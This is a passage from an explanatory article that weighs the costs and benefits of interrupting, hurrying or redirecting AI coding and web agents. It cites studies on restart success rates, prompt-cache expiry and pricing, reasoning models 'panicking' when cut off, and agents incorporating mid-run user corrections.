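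RestartSmart lost 7 of the 80 successes and rescued 33 of the 114 failures, raising the success rate to 71.8 per cent. It used 43.8 per cent more tokens than leaving all the runs alone, while restarting from scratch used 18.2 per cent more. Each additional solved problem therefore took about as many tokens as eight average runs. That may be worth the expense to fix a serious bug, but it is a poor way to save money.

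The timing of the stop also mattered. After an alarm, RestartSmart let the agent make its next edit, then waited until five steps had passed without another. Stopping immediately lost 18.8 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, while waiting lost 8.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues think this is because an immediate stop passes on incomplete changes. With a stricter monitor, which stopped fewer runs, waiting made almost no difference to the overall success rate (69.8 against 69.6 per cent). Still, a user who plans to reuse the work has some reason to let the agent finish a group of related edits before pressing Escape.

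The gains were smaller for the other two models, at 3 to 4 percentage points. For each of these models alone, RestartSmart's advantage over starting from nothing could be due to chance, but it is clear when the results for all three models are pooled. All the tests used the same benchmark and the same simple agent program.

### What a pause does to the cache

A stop can make the next request more expensive even if the user continues the same conversation. In the Copilot records that Liu and colleagues studied, the model could read about 90 per cent of its input from the prompt cache within a turn, but only 55 per cent on the first request of the next turn. This drop covers all breaks between turns, not just interruptions, and in many of them the agent had finished and the user was reading the result.

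The loss depends mainly on how long the user takes to resume. The median share read from the cache was at least 95 per cent after gaps of less than two minutes, about 70 per cent after gaps of two to ten minutes, and close to zero after longer gaps. Someone who presses Escape and types a correction straight away should therefore lose very little, but someone who stops the agent and goes to lunch may lose the whole cache. The share was also low when users returned and chose a different model, averaging only 8 per cent.

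Losing the cache makes rereading a conversation ten times as expensive at GPT-5.5's prices and 50 times as expensive with Claude Fable 5.2, going by the prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. With Fable, the cost of rereading a 200,000-token history rises from about 4 cents to $2.

How long users have before the cache expires depends on how they pay. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* gives a default of one hour for the main conversation when a subscriber is within the plan's included usage, and five minutes under metered billing. People who pay per token therefore have the least time to think before their next request costs more. The five minutes run from the start of the last request, so if the agent took four minutes to write its answer, the user has one left.

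Sometimes a stop makes no difference to the cache. The main conversation normally sends the model nothing while a command runs, so a five-minute cache will already have expired if the command has hung for ten minutes.

Other responses to impatience can also empty the cache. On most Claude models, changing the effort level mid-session makes the model process the whole conversation again. So does turning on fast mode for the first time in a conversation, and Anthropic bills that reprocessing at fast-mode rates. Rewinding to an earlier turn keeps the cache because the remaining text is unchanged. It suits a user who thinks only the last part of the conversation went wrong.

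### Hurrying the model

An impatient user might tell an agent to hurry instead of stopping it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first posted October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested the effect of this on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They gave mathematics and programming questions to mostly small open models and interrupted the reasoning at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its normal length.

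Asking the model to answer faster had little effect on accuracy on easy questions but reduced it by up to 30 per cent on hard ones. Much of the loss came from "panic", the paper's term for when the model abandoned its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Hurrying a model that had nearly finished sometimes made it write more than it would have otherwise, because it used tokens responding to the request.

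The researchers also forced models to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Stopping them earlier generally reduced accuracy more, although one model did slightly better on some tasks when cut off late. On harder questions, an early cut could also make the answer up to ten times as long, because the model kept reasoning inside it. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in code comments. A user who cuts a model off to save time may therefore get a worse answer and save less time than expected.

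These were single questions rather than agent runs. An agent that answers too early may discover the mistake when it runs its tests, or it may take several more steps that depend on the mistake. Wu and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to longer interactions but didn't test this.

Less reasoning can be better when a task has a real deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026) considers cases in which a late answer is worth nothing. It cites results from Gaia2, a test with a simulated clock, where agents did worse on time-sensitive tasks at higher effort. In the decision rule, V falls to zero at the deadline, so an agent that will probably miss it isn't worth continuing, however good its work is. A user who knows the deadline in advance can choose a lower effort setting at the start, which avoids the risk of panic and the loss of the cache.

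### Redirecting the agent

A user who sees how to improve a run can send a message and let the agent continue. This keeps the work done so far and requires only the time to write the message and any extra work the agent does in response. In the worked example, each 10 percentage points a message adds to the chance of success is worth $3.

Other agents besides Claude Code accept messages in the middle of a turn. GitHub's *steering and queueing* distinguishes between a message that enters the current turn and one that waits until the turn ends. The coding platform Replit sends messages to the current turn by default, according to its *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. In Claude Code, a user can also press a keyboard shortcut to move a slow command, such as a long build, to the background. The agent can then do something else without anyone having to stop the command.

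The best evidence on redirection comes from agents that use websites. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks, such as shopping or finding a route. In one version, the agent began with an incomplete request, received the missing detail in a message 60 per cent of the way through its run, and continued without a reset. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks with the message and 22 without it. With the message, it took one fewer action on average and wrote only 138 more tokens.

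The message contained information the agent needed, so these gains don't show that redirecting an agent is better than leaving a well-informed one alone. They also don't show the effect of telling an agent to hurry. But they do show that an agent can often use a correction without starting again. Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the message.

The experiment is less reassuring about the harm a message can do. Only one to five tasks per model succeeded without the message and failed with it, but few tasks succeeded without it to begin with. Mistral Large 3 completed 14 tasks without the message, and 5 of those failed with it. Opus completed 22, and 1 of those failed. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent doesn't always succeed twice at the same task.

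In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user told it to use a different starting point. It acknowledged the message but left the old address in the website's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. A coding agent could similarly agree to a new approach but leave parts of the old one in the code.

Whether users should redirect early or late is less clear. Opus's success rate was 57 per cent when the message arrived 80 per cent of the way through the run, and 47 per cent when it arrived 20 per cent of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do better with early messages. However, they report identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions tested, so some of the numbers were probably copied by mistake.

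In the experiments on single questions, accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when Wu and colleagues corrected a question with new information late in the model's reasoning. Models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem. Adding a short note that the user had confirmed the change fixed this on the two easier sets of mathematics questions but only partly fixed it on the harder tasks. With that note, incorporating the correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

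Advice from another model can't reliably replace a user who knows what is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 monitored a coding agent and sent it corrections, at a cost of 12 to 15 cents per task. The agent's success rate rose by 4.2 percentage points when it ran on the small Qwen3.5-9B, but fell by 3.2 points when it ran on the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. Both changes fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang and colleagues think frequent corrections disrupt a strong agent's own approach.
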